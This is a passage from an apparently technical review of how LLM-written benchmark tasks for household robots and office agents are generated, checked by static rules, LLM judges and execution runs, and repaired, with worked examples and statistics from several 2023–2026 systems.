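They took 24 tasks from three existing benchmarks covering terminal work, science and office automation. A target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted each task six times. An author agent then received one of the tasks along with the records of those attempts, and had 45 minutes to write a new task that would bring out the same behaviors. The target model attempted the new task six times too. The score for each new task is a product:

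score = gate × difficulty × quality

- **Gate** is 0 if the task has any of eight disqualifying defects, and 1 otherwise. The defects include a verifier that never checks the answer, an answer that the solver can find without doing the work, and a copy of the original task with the names changed.
- **Difficulty** is 1 if the target model solves the task between one and four times out of six, and 0 otherwise.
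- **Quality** depends on a list of behaviors that another model drew up from the original attempts and that the author never sees. One such behavior is settling a conflict between two sources by comparing their dates, without reading whether one replaces the other. If the list has N behaviors, quality is the number that the new task brings out, divided by 0.6N (rounded up), with a maximum of 1.

If the list has five behaviors, a task that brings out three of them earns full marks for behaviors. If a sound task brings out only two, and the target model solves it in three of six attempts, it scores 1 × 1 × 2/3, or about 0.67. If the model solves the same task in all six attempts, the score is 0.

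In one successful delivery, Kimi K3 started from a task that asked the agent to find an urgent email and post a summary of it to Slack. The target model had solved this task every time. Kimi K3 turned it into a shift handover, in which the agent has to read ten emails from a monitoring system, work out which critical incidents are still open, and post only those. The target model solved the new version in two of six attempts.

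Most deliveries went less well. Each author wrote two tasks for each original:

| Author | Score | Right difficulty | Of those, passed the gate | Quality of tasks that passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.184 | 21.3% | 90% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.177 | 21.3% | 100% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.139 | 14.6% | 100% | 0.95 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.130 | 21.7% | 90% | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.097 | 25.0% | 42% | 0.93 |

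No author scored as high as 0.20 out of 1, and between 75% and 85% of the delivered tasks failed on difficulty. The authors were good at aiming a task at a behavior but predicted poorly how often the target model would solve it.

Luo and colleagues reject a task that the target model never solves because it is no use for training that model. A benchmark needs some tasks that current models can't solve, as long as the tasks are valid, so the rejections don't mean that at least 75% of LLM-written benchmark tasks are bad. The gate is closer to what a benchmark builder cares about, but the table's gate column covers only tasks that the target model had solved at least once, so it leaves out any impossible tasks.

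When the time limit rose from 45 to 180 minutes per task, Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, while the cost of a usable task stayed at around $12. The longer runs also used a higher reasoning setting, so time may not account for the whole gain. Luo and colleagues argue that 45 minutes leaves little time to test and adjust a draft, because the model writing a task can learn the draft's pass rate only by running the target model on it.

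### Typical defects

The most basic defect in a task is a reference to something that isn't in the environment, such as an invented object in a household or, more often in office software, a missing record. In *Gym-Anything*, one agent builds each environment and another audits it. For Visallo, a program for investigators, the auditor found that three of the five task descriptions listed data as already loaded, although no script loaded any. For OpenELIS, a laboratory system, one task was to validate test results, but the database contained none.

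*Gym-Anything* also measures how common such mismatches are. For its main collection of roughly 12,000 tasks, an agent writes and tests about five tasks per application, and a cheaper LLM then writes 75 more from those examples without running anything. In a trial on ten applications, a vision model compared each task's description with a screenshot of its starting state. The two matched for 88.9% of the tasks when the LLM had the tested examples, and for 55.2% when it had none.

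An LLM compared 434,699 pairs of tasks in the *Gym-Anything* collection and judged only 0.65% of them to be nearly interchangeable or to have one task contained in the other. Because each task appears in many pairs, the share of tasks with at least one close match is higher, at roughly 18% (about 10,000 of the 12,220 tasks had none). In *AutoDataBench*, models had an incentive to copy, since a task that stays close to the original is likely to be about as hard. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the most deliveries at the right difficulty, with 12, but only 5 of them passed the gate.

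An instruction can also conflict with the goal or the software. *Embodied-BenchForge* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which agents build household and robotics benchmarks. It reports a task whose instruction gave four destinations, all different from those in the goal that the program checked. In another example, the agent had to name the utensil beside an apple. The stored answer was a spatula, but the image and the object record both showed a ladle, so an agent that answered correctly would have failed.

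In *Gym-Anything*, the instruction for one task in a psychology program was to respond with the arrow keys, but the experiment accepted only the shift keys. An LLM that writes the instruction without looking at the screen has no way to notice this mistake, which a person who knows the program would notice at once.

Such errors are common enough that checking makes a large difference. When Jiang and colleagues removed verification and repair from their pipeline, the share of valid items fell from 93.7% to 62.4%. These items are questions about recorded scenes and have fewer parts than a task an agent must carry out, so the figures may not apply to long tasks.

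Some instructions give away the answer or the steps. In one *Gym-Anything* task, the agent had to count certain packets in a network recording and save the number, and the instructions gave the correct answer, "19", as an example of the format. Other instructions listed every menu and button in order, which was the most frequently flagged problem in the audits. Such a task may still take many steps, but the agent only has to follow directions.

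Authors also tend to assert difficulty without measuring it. PRISM's tiers and AgentSynth's levels are labels that the builders assign before any model attempts the task. In *AutoDataBench*, the authors could measure difficulty but often made poor use of the opportunity. Luo and colleagues read the records of all five authors and found the same habits in each, though they didn't count how often these occurred. The authors spent most of their time reading the earlier attempts and left little for trial runs. They made tasks harder by adding steps and tightening tolerances, although the target model had failed on a matter of judgment. Sometimes an author added a condition that would have made the task hard, then explained it in the instruction to be fair to the solver. Others ran a draft once, made a large change based on that single result, and delivered the new version untested.

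## Checking a task against the environment by rule

A static check is a program that compares a task with a description of its environment, without running the task. It can catch some defects in LLM-written tasks, such as an instruction that mentions a dishwasher when the simulator's list of objects doesn't include one. The check is fast and gives the same result every time, so a builder can apply it to every candidate task an LLM writes.

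### Six conditions

The description of a simulated home lists its objects and places (the set E), the actions an agent can perform (A), and the facts that are true at the start (s₀). The task includes an instruction, a goal, and the steps that should achieve it.

| Check | Condition | A task that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The named things exist | Objects ∪ Locations ⊆ E | Put the mug in the dishwasher, in a home without one |
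| The actions are supported | Actions in the steps ⊆ A | Fold the towels, in a simulator with no folding |
| The objects afford the actions | For each action a on an object o: Required(a) ⊆ Properties(o) | Switch on a lamp that has no switch |
| The preconditions can be met | Each precondition is in s₀ or is an effect of some action in A | Take a plate from a locked cabinet when no action unlocks it |
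| The places are reachable | For each place x, a path leads from the agent's start to x | Fetch a broom from a room with no doorway |
| The goal is not already true | The goal is false in s₀ | Close a fridge that is closed |

*SCOPE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks the existence condition with a set test. It is a pipeline that generates training data for robot planners and is unrelated to SCOPER. An LLM invents a scene and writes an instruction for it. A program then extracts the objects and locations from the instruction and discards the task if any are missing from the scene. The test depends on what the program extracts, so an instruction that names no objects or locations passes automatically, because the empty set is a subset of every set. SCOPE deliberately produces some vague instructions of this kind, such as "I'm thirsty".

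An instruction rarely lists the actions it requires, so checking the next three conditions takes another source for the steps. In SCOPE, the LLM works out a chain of actions from a vocabulary of nine, such as open, pour and slice, before it writes the instruction.

Affordances are the actions that an object permits. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026), an evaluation of LLMs in the household simulator VirtualHome, lists actions with the properties they require. For example, an object must be marked CAN_OPEN to be closed and SITTABLE to be sat on. In an example from *TaskGround* (2026), a paper on household agents, a person going to bed wants the home dark. Agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 try to switch off a ceiling lamp, and the simulator returns an error because the lamp lacks the property HAS_SWITCH. The task itself was sound, since its goal included only lights and devices with switches,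 but an LLM writing a task can make the same mistake.

The precondition test in the table is weak. Suppose the key to a locked cabinet is inside it. A task that requires unlocking the cabinet still passes, because "unlocked" is an effect of the unlocking action and "holding the key" is an effect of picking it up. A stricter program starts with the facts in s₀, adds the effects of every action whose preconditions are already in the set, and repeats this until nothing new appears. "Unlocked" never enters the set, so the task fails. This program still ignores the facts that actions delete. For example, a robot that has picked up an apple still counts as having an empty gripper. The program can therefore pass a task that no sequence of actions can complete, and ruling out such tasks requires a planner.

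A program can check reachability with a path search. The scene graph that Lim and colleagues extract for PRISM already links rooms that share a doorway, so the program only has to follow the links.

### Six candidate tasks for a small flat

Suppose a simulator describes a flat as follows:

- Doorways: kitchen–hall and hall–bedroom.
- Kitchen: a counter; a closed fridge that can hold things inside or on top; a mug on the counter.
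- Bedroom: a bed; a desk; a book on the bed; a ceiling light that is off and has no switch.
- Storeroom: a broom.
- Agent: in the hall with empty hands. It can walk, open, close, pick up, put in, put on, switch on and switch off.

An LLM proposes six tasks, each with an instruction and a coded goal:

| Instruction | Coded goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put the mug in the dishwasher. | inside(mug, dishwasher) | Fails: there is no dishwasher |
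| Turn on the bedroom light. | switched_on(ceiling light) | Fails: the light has no switch |
| Bring the broom to the kitchen. | in_room(broom, kitchen) | Fails: no doorway leads to the storeroom |
| Make sure the fridge is closed. | closed(fridge) | Fails: the goal is already true |
| Put the book on the desk. | on(book, desk) | Passes, rightly |
| Put the mug in the fridge. | on(mug, fridge) | Passes, wrongly |

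The last task satisfies all six conditions. The mug and the fridge exist, the agent can reach both, and it can put the mug in the fridge or on top of it. But the instruction says to put the mug in the fridge, while the goal requires it to be on top, so an agent that follows the instruction fails. Comparing the names in the instruction with those in the goal wouldn't catch the error, because both contain exactly "mug" and "fridge". A program would have to translate "in the fridge" into a logical relation, which is the step the LLM got wrong.

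### PARTNR and filtering at scale

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) introduced large-scale filtering of LLM-written household tasks. In this benchmark from Meta, a robot and a person share chores. It has 100,000 training tasks and another 2,000 for validation and testing, set in 60 simulated houses.

To produce the first batch, a program listed the rooms and furniture in each house. An LLM used this list and a catalog of objects to write tasks and their starting conditions. For example, "Clear dishes from the living room" had to start with several dishes in the living room. The program then set up each task in the simulator and removed those that needed a missing room or an unsupported action, such as folding. The filter discarded many tasks because the LLM often invented things.

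Most of the remaining tasks involved the same objects, such as dishes, or similar rooms, such as the kitchen and the dining room. Chang and colleagues say that filtering tends to reduce diversity, but they give no measurements from before and after, and the LLM may have favored dishes from the start. People then edited the instructions to vary the objects and to balance four types of task: those with no constraints, with spatial constraints, with a required order, and with something only the human partner can do. This produced 1,000 checked tasks.

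Editing 100,000 tasks by hand was impractical, so the team used the 1,000 checked tasks as examples. The LLM received a new house and one checked task, and adapted the task to the house. For example, "Clear all dishes from the living room" might become "Clear all toys from the bedroom". The team estimates that it filtered or edited about 90% of the free-form instructions but only about 10% of the adapted ones. The 90% includes edits made for variety, so it is not the rate of infeasible tasks. Still, the wide gap suggests that a checked example helps an LLM more than a list of a house's contents does.

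Another LLM wrote the verifiers. Supplying it with the corrected verifier from the matching example raised its accuracy from 50% to 92%. The team inspected 100 of the scaled-up tasks of each type by hand:

| Type of task | Sound instruction | Correct verifier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 89% | 97% | 86% |
| Spatial | 87% | 85% | 74% |
| Ordered | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Includes a human-only action | 93% | 91% | 85% |
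| Average | 90% | 92% | 83% |

Many of the instruction errors are of the kind that the filter was meant to remove. Of the 40 faulty instructions in the sample of 400, 20 mentioned something that wasn't in the house, such as a washing machine, and at least six described a goal that was already true. Chang and colleagues explain that ordinary language has a looser connection to a scene than code does. For example, a house may have no dining room but have a table in the living room where people eat. A filter that requires an exact match rejects "dining table" in that house, while a lenient one may let through a washing machine that doesn't exist. The filter did remove invented objects from the verifiers, because verifiers refer to objects by identifiers such as `table_4`, which a program can look up.

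People corrected all the validation and test tasks and 2,000 of the training tasks. If the 83% holds for the rest, roughly 17,000 training tasks have a faulty instruction, a faulty verifier or both. According to the paper, people attempted every task and the team removed any that nobody solved in six tries, but the human trials it reports cover only 1,000 validation and test tasks. The error rates come from Llama 3 and Code Llama, which are far weaker than current models.

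### From discarding tasks to repairing them

PARTNR's filter removed a task that had an error, but later systems often send the error back for repair. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. RoboLab, a benchmark for robot arms, returns syntax errors and invalid object references to the LLM that wrote the task. Embodied-BenchForge also combines verification with repair. HARBOR checks a task's initialization, termination, actions and observations. Scene2Demo links subtasks through a graph of objects and actions and generates conditions that a program can run. FATE separates static checks from tests that execute the task.

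SCOPE repairs the scene. For example, if its planner can't find a way to switch on a device, a program looks up the action in a table of preconditions, finds that the device must be "powerable", and adds that property. If an action isn't in the table, an LLM proposes what to add. Li, Gao and colleagues tested SCOPE on 300 instructions for LLM-invented scenes that contained errors. As graded by an LLM, SCOPE produced a fully successful plan for 70.7% of the instructions, against 46.3% for DELTA, the best of the planning methods that couldn't change the scene. The comparison favors SCOPE because it was the only method that could.

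A fairer test is whether the repaired data trains a better planner. The researchers trained the same small model on 10,000 examples from each method and tested it on scenes taken directly from a simulator. With ordinary training scenes, the success rate was 58.0% for SCOPE's data and 50.7% for DELTA's. With more varied scenes, the rates were 63.0% and 59.7%. Repair seems to help, but by less than the 12-point gain in the paper's abstract, which combines the effects of repair and more varied scenes.

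This kind of repair is possible because SCOPE's scenes exist only as descriptions. If a fixed simulator contains a ceiling lamp without a switch, writing "has switch" in the scene graph doesn't add one, so the task is still impossible but the static check no longer detects the problem. Qin and colleagues also warn that a repair can change a task's difficulty or meaning, and recommend checking that the objective is still the same.

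### The same checks for office software

Static checks don't need a physical scene. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawEnvKit*, use them on tasks for agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works through software tools. The tasks run on imitation versions of services such as Gmail, a calendar and a customer database. An LLM first splits a user's request into actions, objects and constraints. Another LLM call writes the task, including its data and scoring rules. A validator then runs three checks:

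- The format check applies 12 rules. Every service and function that the task mentions must exist, every file path must have a matching file, and no action may be both forbidden by the safety rules and required for a full score.
- The coverage check compares the task with the original request. Each action must be available as a tool and count toward the score. Each constraint must appear in a safety or scoring rule. Each object must appear in the stored data, the instruction or the grading guidelines.
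- The feasibility check looks for impossible requests, such as retrieving tomorrow's emails, and for scoring criteria that depend on information the agent can't get.

If a task fails, the system generates it again up to three times and then drops it.

The format rules closely match the household conditions, with services in place of rooms and functions in place of physical actions. The rule against contradictions has no equivalent among the six conditions. The feasibility check is a single LLM call rather than a rule. An instruction that asks about an invoice satisfies the rule for objects just by containing the word "invoice", even if the stored data contains no invoice. This gap is serious because missing records are a typical defect of LLM-written office tasks.

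One of the paper's own examples seems to have the same problem. The agent must restore a production database, corrupted by a crash, from its journal. The only file supplied is a text file with recovery instructions and details of the database. Its path is valid, so the task passes the rule about paths, even though the database itself isn't supplied.

Li, Li and colleagues used this system to produce 1,040 tasks for about $80 in model fees. They report that 100% of the tasks are valid, which follows from the method because the system discards any task its validator rejects. They also had an LLM rate how well each task's instruction, tools and scoring fit together, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.59. Human-written tasks from an existing benchmark scored 0.51, but they note that the LLM couldn't read the grading code for those. The 0.59 is hard to interpret without human ratings, though it suggests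 that a task can satisfy every structural rule and still have scoring that doesn't match its instruction.

### A language model as the judge

An LLM can compare the meaning of an instruction with that of a goal, which the rules above can't do. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on the same tasks. In its simulator, a robot arm moves objects around a table. OpenAI's o1 wrote new tasks as code, using a list of the objects in a scene with their dimensions, a library of success conditions and some example tasks. A program checked that the code was valid and referred only to allowed objects. For a task such as putting one object inside another, it also checked that the inner object would fit with room to spare.

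This process produced 812 tasks for 59 scenes. The researchers then gave o1 each instruction with its success conditions and had it score the pair on six points: whether the two agreed about the relation, the target state, the objects and the quantities, whether the instruction was clear, and whether a typical robot could do the task. o1 judged 76% of the tasks aligned, 23% partly aligned and about 1% misaligned. Instructions that join several requests with words such as "and" had the highest share of fully aligned tasks, at 91%. Tasks about color and counting had the lowest shares, at 57% and 60%.

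Yang and colleagues interpret this as strong overall quality, but the same model wrote and judged the tasks, and they report no human verdicts for comparison. If o1 gets a success condition wrong when it writes a task, it is likely to make the same mistake when it judges the task. Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks are faulty. An independent judge that catches 80% of the faults leaves four faulty tasks. If half of the faults come from mistakes that the judge also makes, it passes all ten of those and catches eight of the other ten, which leaves 12. Running the same judge again would remove few of them. A different model might help, although models trained on similar text may make some of the same mistakes.

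A judge can also reject sound tasks. The researchers attribute the low score for color to the difficulty of linking a color to a particular object. A judge given only the instruction and the code cannot determine whether `cube_2` is red, so "partly aligned" may reflect its uncertainty. Its feasibility score is also indirect, because it is based on what robots can typically do and not on a trial in the scene.

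Even so, a judge would have a good chance of catching the fridge task in the small flat, because it compares relations directly, and "in" and "on" are different relations. The six conditions don't cover ambiguity, but a judge can also detect that "Set the table for dinner" doesn't specify how many people are coming, which Chang and colleagues list as an ambiguity that an agent can't resolve.

A rule is better than an LLM for checking questions of fact. A program can look up whether `cube_2` is in the scene, and using an LLM for this only adds a chance of error. An LLM is more useful for judging whether two descriptions mean the same thing, provided that people check a sample of its verdicts. Yang and colleagues say that a user must review the generated scenes and tasks.

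### What the rules miss and what they wrongly reject

A rule can check only what the environment's description records. RoboLab's program can test whether an object fits in a container because its catalog contains dimensions. In a simulator that records only "container" and "grabbable", a large pan passes the check for a small drawer. A rule also can't account for weight, slippery surfaces, or a shelf that is in the right room but too high for the robot if the description omits those details.

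The form of the rule also affects which errors it catches. Chang and colleagues mention the instruction "Move 4 cups to the dining table" in a house with two cups. It passes the set test because the house contains cups, and rejecting it would require a rule that counts them. Another example asks for scissors on the coffee table and a bowl next to them on the counter. Each placement is possible on its own, but the two can't both be true. A builder can add rules for counts and conflicting locations, but each new rule covers only the kind of mistake somebody has already noticed.

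Strict rules also discard tasks that an agent could do. In the action list printed in *Structured Self-Consistency*, one object can be put inside another only if the second can be opened. A fruit bowl doesn't open, so a program that applied this rule literally would reject putting an apple in the bowl. Another action on the list, which places an object "onto or into" something, has no such requirement, so whether the task passes depends on which action the LLM chose. If the program that mapped the small flat missed a doorway to the storeroom, the check would also reject the broom task, even though an agent could do it.

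False rejections are harder to notice than false acceptances, because nobody sees the discarded tasks. They can also narrow a benchmark if the filter removes unusual uses of objects more often than ordinary ones. RoboLab's generated tasks mention 88% of the movable objects in an average scene but use only 29% of the available success conditions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the LLM tends to choose a few conditions that work reliably. A builder can estimate how many valid tasks the filter rejects by having people review a random sample of the rejected tasks.

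The rule that a task's goal must not already be true would also reject tasks in which the agent should change nothing. It would remove τ-bench's deliberately impossible requests, which should leave the booking unchanged, and a household task that tests whether an agent leaves a closed fridge alone. A builder who wants such tasks has to exempt them from the rule.

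## Running a task to show that it can be solved

A static check misses any problem that the environment's description leaves out, such as a shelf too high for the robot. An execution check can find such problems because it runs something in the environment and tests the result. A builder can replay a stored reference solution, have a planner search for one, or let a solver agent attempt the task.

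### What a pass and a failure prove

| What runs | A pass proves | A failure proves |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | These actions lead from the initial state to a state that the verifier accepts | These actions don't work, though others might |
| Planner | A solution exists in the planner's model of the environment | No solution exists in that model, if the search was complete. If the search ran out of time, nothing |
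| Solver agent | An agent with these tools can reach a state that the verifier accepts | These particular attempts failed |

Of these checks, a replay takes the least work, and it is one of the two automatic tests in τ²-bench. The replay doesn't use the instruction, so a task can pass even if its instruction asks for something else.

In a simulator with realistic physics, a single successful replay could also be luck. For the interactive tasks in Embodied-BenchForge, Jiang and colleagues therefore require a valid solution to succeed in repeated runs. They also run incomplete and incorrect solutions, which the verifier must reject. A separate check restores the saved initial state and compares it with the original, because a solution recorded from one starting state may fail from another. Building and validating 20 interactive tasks took 1.5 hours, or about four and a half minutes per task,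 whereas the same system produced about two questions per second about recorded scenes.

A planner's result depends on how accurately it models the environment. *RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of puzzles for a two-armed robot, tested two planners that both ran on GPT-4o and knew where every object was. One assumed that every action would succeed, while the other had to carry out its actions through a scripted controller. In a task that involves placing a cup on a slippery slope, the first planner succeeded in every trial and the second in 10%. The plan was sound, but the robot usually failed to carry it out. Neither planner searched exhaustively, so their failures on other tasks don't show that those tasks are impossible.

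Of the three, only the solver agent has to work from the instruction, so its success is some evidence that the instruction contains enough information. That evidence disappears if the solver receives hints, as it does in *A Matter of TASTE*, and is weaker if the solver gets several attempts. In the earlier example with two mugs, only one of which counts, an agent that picks at random passes half the time and has a 94% chance of passing at least once in four attempts.

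### How a solver agent discards solvable tasks

Suppose an agent has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, and the builder discards the task if all n attempts fail. The chance of discarding a solvable task is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2 and n = 4, this is 0.8⁴, or 41%. With p = 0.9, it is 0.01%. The filter therefore removes hard tasks and keeps easy ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 solvable tasks if half have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.2:

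| Attempts per task | Easy tasks kept | Hard tasks kept | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 4 | 500 | 295 | 37% |
| 14 | 500 | 478 | 49% |

The filter also inflates scores. The agent would average 55% on the full set but 64% on the tasks the filter keeps after four attempts.

Allowing more attempts per task reduces the bias but also makes it more likely that an impossible task is accepted. If the verifier wrongly accepts 5% of attempts at an impossible task, the chance that it accepts at least one is 19% with four attempts and 51% with 14.

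More attempts also don't help with tasks that are beyond the solver. An average success rate of 20% could mean that the solver has a 40% chance of success per attempt on half the tasks and no chance on the other half. Requiring at least one success in four attempts would then discard 56% of the tasks, and no number of attempts would recover the half that the solver can't solve.

In one such RoboWits task, the robot has to rest a ball on top of a pole, which works only if it first stacks three rings around the pole so that the top ring forms a cup. Three trained robot policies had 50 trials each at the basic version, and a policy built on GPT-6 Astra had ten. All 160 trials failed, but people operating the simulated robot by remote control had completed the task, and the trained policies had learned from recordings of those successes. The ten failures are also weak evidence that the GPT-6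 Astra policy can't do the task, because an agent with a success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

A builder can limit the bias by checking a task more closely when a solver fails it. The task should stay in the benchmark if its instruction is clear and a reference solution or a person can complete it. If such tasks are removed, the benchmark will contain only tasks that some agent could already do when it was built.

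### GenSim's checks in 2023

An early system for generating robot tasks relied mainly on replay. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *GenSim*, had GPT-4 write tasks for a simulated robot arm that picks up objects and places them on a table. They started with 10 tasks written by people and ended up with 120 new ones. Each task was a program that set up the objects and defined the goals, and running it produced a demonstration by the robot. The task had to pass three checks in order:

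- **Syntax:** the code is valid Python in the expected format.
- **Runtime:** the code runs without errors, such as a reference to an object file that doesn't exist.
- **Completion:** the robot achieves every subgoal in the demonstration and earns the full reward.

GPT-4 then judged whether each surviving task was new enough to keep and whether its code matched its description. It answered three times, and the task entered the library only if the answers agreed.

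Wang and colleagues also had three people with different amounts of experience with robot simulation review 30 generated tasks. The reviewers watched videos of the demonstrations, mainly to see whether the robot's actions matched the instruction, and spent between 5 and 17 seconds per task on average. The three reviewers passed 80%, 63% and 41% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues report that the pass rates are above 50%, which is true of the average but not of the third reviewer. They acknowledge that the judgments are probably subjective, and the reviewers disagreed so much that none of the three figures is a reliable estimate of how many tasks were sound.

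Wang and colleagues admit that a task can pass all three checks even if its instruction doesn't match its behavior. In one example, the instruction is to place each cylinder on the stand of the same color, but the code has the robot stack as many cylinders as possible on one block. The robot succeeds at stacking them, so the task passes. Training a policy on that task alone wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the policy would learn from demonstrations that follow the code.

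GPT-4 was much weaker than current models, so the pass rates are mainly of historical interest. But the gap in the checks does not depend on the model, because when the same code produces both the solution and the verifier, a replay compares that code with itself.

### Repairing the step that failed

GenSim filtered out tasks that failed its checks. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FATE*, try to repair such tasks instead. Their pipeline generates household tasks for a simulated robot with one arm on a moving base. It separates two kinds of failure:

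- A static failure is detectable before the robot moves. For example, an ingredient may be too big for its pot, or two objects may overlap.
- A dynamic failure appears only during execution, such as a grasp that slips, a collision, or a movement that the robot never manages to learn.

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, checks for static and dynamic failures and chooses a repair. In a task about heating food, the scene starts jumbled, with a raw egg as the food. The static repair rearranges the objects and replaces the egg with a meal. The robot then fails to grasp the food, so the pipeline plans a new motion. When a collision then stops the robot from inserting the food, the pipeline resizes an object. After each dynamic failure, the pipeline returns to a checkpoint before the failed step instead of rerunning the whole task.

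Wei and colleagues compared four versions of task generation, including a successor to GenSim:

| Version | Feasible overall | Tasks with a valid scene | Share of those that the robot can complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 12.6% | 41.5% | 30.4% |
| GenSim-V2 | 29.8% | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| FATE, static repair only | 65.4% | 93.8% | 69.7% |
| FATE, both repairs | 92.1% | 97.5% | 94.5% |

Each overall figure is the product of the two figures to its right. Static repair accounts for most of the gain, but a third of the tasks remained infeasible without execution. The contribution of each kind of repair also varies by task. For opening a sliding window, static repair alone reached 20.6%, dynamic repair alone 41.8%, and the two together about 88%.

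The 92.1% is weaker evidence of feasibility than it appears, because the pipeline keeps adjusting a task until its own solvers succeed, and the evaluation then uses the same types of solver to decide whether the task is feasible. A test with people or an unrelated agent would better show whether others can complete the tasks.

The repair results also show that a solver's failure is weak evidence that a task is impossible. The robot failed to learn a movement in 76 cases, and the pipeline fixed 58 of them by tuning the learning process, for example by changing the reward. If nothing in the scene changed, those 58 tasks were possible from the start. The vision-language model also had trouble telling an impossible task from a poor solver. On a human-labeled test set, it found 94% of semantic problems, such as an object unsuited to the requested action, but only 81% of dynamic failures.

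Wei and colleagues go further and build the solver into their definition of feasibility. For each task τ, they define μ(τ) as the share of possible controllers that would complete the task reliably, weighted by how likely the learning algorithm is to start from each one. A task counts as feasible only if μ(τ) is above a threshold, δ_min. If one controller in a million works and the threshold is one in a thousand, the task counts as infeasible. This makes sense for training, where a task that the robot can't learn wastes computing time, but a benchmark that used the same definition would exclude its hardest tasks.

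### Tracing a defect to its source

Some defects begin several steps before the check that detects them. Embodied-BenchForge (Jiang et al.) sets requirements, called a contract, that each intermediate product, such as a scene record, an instruction or a verifier, must meet before the next step can use it. The system also records which products each one came from. When a check fails, the system looks for the earliest faulty product, repairs it, and rebuilds only what depends on it. The repaired version must meet the same requirements as the original. If no repair works, the system discards the item.

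One of their questions concerned the path of a four-legged robot, and the correct answer depended on the direction the camera faced at the end. The diagram took this direction from position 600, but the final image came from position 1,182. Changing only the answer would have left the diagram wrong, so the system corrected the step that had joined the image and the position data, then rebuilt the question.

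To find out which parts of the process mattered, the researchers requested 1,000 questions about aerial photographs from several versions of the system. The last column here is a calculation from their totals:

| Version | Valid questions | Tokens used | Tokens per valid question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection only at the end | 10.4% | 1.53 million | 14,700 |
| No contracts | 62.2% | 2.19 million | 3,500 |
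| No tracing of defects | 91.8% | 3.93 million | 4,300 |
| Full system | 93.7% | 2.62 million | 2,800 |

Tracing mainly saves money. The contracts affect validity much more, but a question counts as "valid" if it meets the system's mandatory requirements, so removing the step that enforces them is almost bound to lower validity. Human ratings provide more independent evidence. Average quality across all six sets of questions fell from 91.3 to 68.0 when the researchers removed verification and repair altogether. They report no such comparison for the 220 interactive tasks, where execution checks matter most.

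### A goal that contradicts its instruction

The task mentioned earlier, whose instruction and hidden goal gave different destinations for all four objects, is one of these interactive tasks. It is set in a kitchen:

| Object | Destination in the instruction | Destination in the hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Heated apple | Dining table | Counter |
| Sliced potato | Counter | Dining table |
| Egg | Counter | Dining table |
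| Butter knife | Counter | Dining table |

Replaying the reference solution would not reveal this defect if that solution followed the hidden goal, because a robot can easily put an apple on the counter. A planner would not reveal it either, since it also works from the goal. A solver agent that follows the instruction would fail on every attempt. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction without a single invalid action and still failed. A builder who discarded all unsolved tasks would have rejected this one as impossible, although only its goal needed correcting.

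The system found the contradiction by extracting subgoals from the instruction and comparing them with those in the coded goal. Because the task's summary and detailed instructions agreed with each other, the system changed the goal rather than the instructions. It then rebuilt the verifier and discarded the old reference solution and test results, which were based on the wrong goal. The repaired task had to pass the validity check, the completion test and the initial-state check again.

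Another kitchen task had the same defect. When a shared template causes a defect in several tasks, the system corrects the template.

Other robotics systems have this problem. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed attempts in a system called OpenRUA. In about a quarter of the failures, the success condition was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. The record of a failed attempt is therefore worth reading before anyone blames the agent or deletes the task.

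### When a repair changes the task

In the kitchen task, the repair changed the goal and kept the instruction. Jiang and colleagues describe another task whose instruction was only the placeholder "Test Bed", while its hidden goal was to put a book on the bed. The system wrote a new instruction to fit that goal and moved the task from the long set to the short one because it contained only one subtask. Both repairs were reasonable, but neither rule would work for every task. If the system always kept the goal and rewrote the instruction, the kitchen task would have become a different assignment from the one its author wrote.

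Repairs to a scene can remove the difficulty of a task without changing its instruction. FATE can replace, add, remove, move or resize objects. In one RoboWits task, a cube lies at the bottom of a container whose opening is too narrow for the robot's gripper, and the robot has to work out that it can pour the cube out. A repair program that treated the narrow opening as a defect would widen it, and the robot could then complete the task without working that out.

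Wei and colleagues try to prevent such changes with a limit on how far repaired tasks may drift from the originals:

E[D(τ, A(τ))] ≤ ε

D measures the difference in meaning between a task τ and its repaired version A(τ), E is the average over all generated tasks, and ε is the largest average difference allowed. Because the limit applies to the average, a single task can still change a lot. If ε is 0.1, for example, one task in ten can have a difference of 1 if the other nine are unchanged. The paper's experiments cover feasibility, variety and the success of repairs, but they don't measure D, so it's unclear how much the repaired tasks changed.

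Running the solver agent before and after a repair gives a rough check on whether the task's difficulty changed. If the agent's success rate jumps from 20% to 90%, the repair probably did more than fix a defect. This check doesn't work for a task that was impossible before the repair, because there is no earlier success rate to compare with, so a person has to compare the two versions instead.

### Rejecting tasks with shortcuts

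Execution checks test whether a task has any solution. The builder of a puzzle task also needs to know that no solution skips the puzzle. In one RoboWits task, the robot must pick up a bank card that lies flat on a small table and is too thin to grip. The intended solution is to drag it to the edge with an eraser. If the card already stuck out over the edge, the robot could pick it up without using the eraser.

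In RoboWits, an LLM agent reviews each proposed task together with its intended solution. It rejects tasks that the simulator can't represent, tasks whose solution requires extreme precision or very fast motion, and tasks that have a much easier solution than the intended one. The pipeline also creates harder versions of each puzzle. For instance, it fixes a narrow container to the table so that the robot can't pour out the cube inside, and adds a long spoon that fits through the opening. If the reviewing agent rejects a new version, another agent has up to three rounds to revise it before the pipeline drops it.

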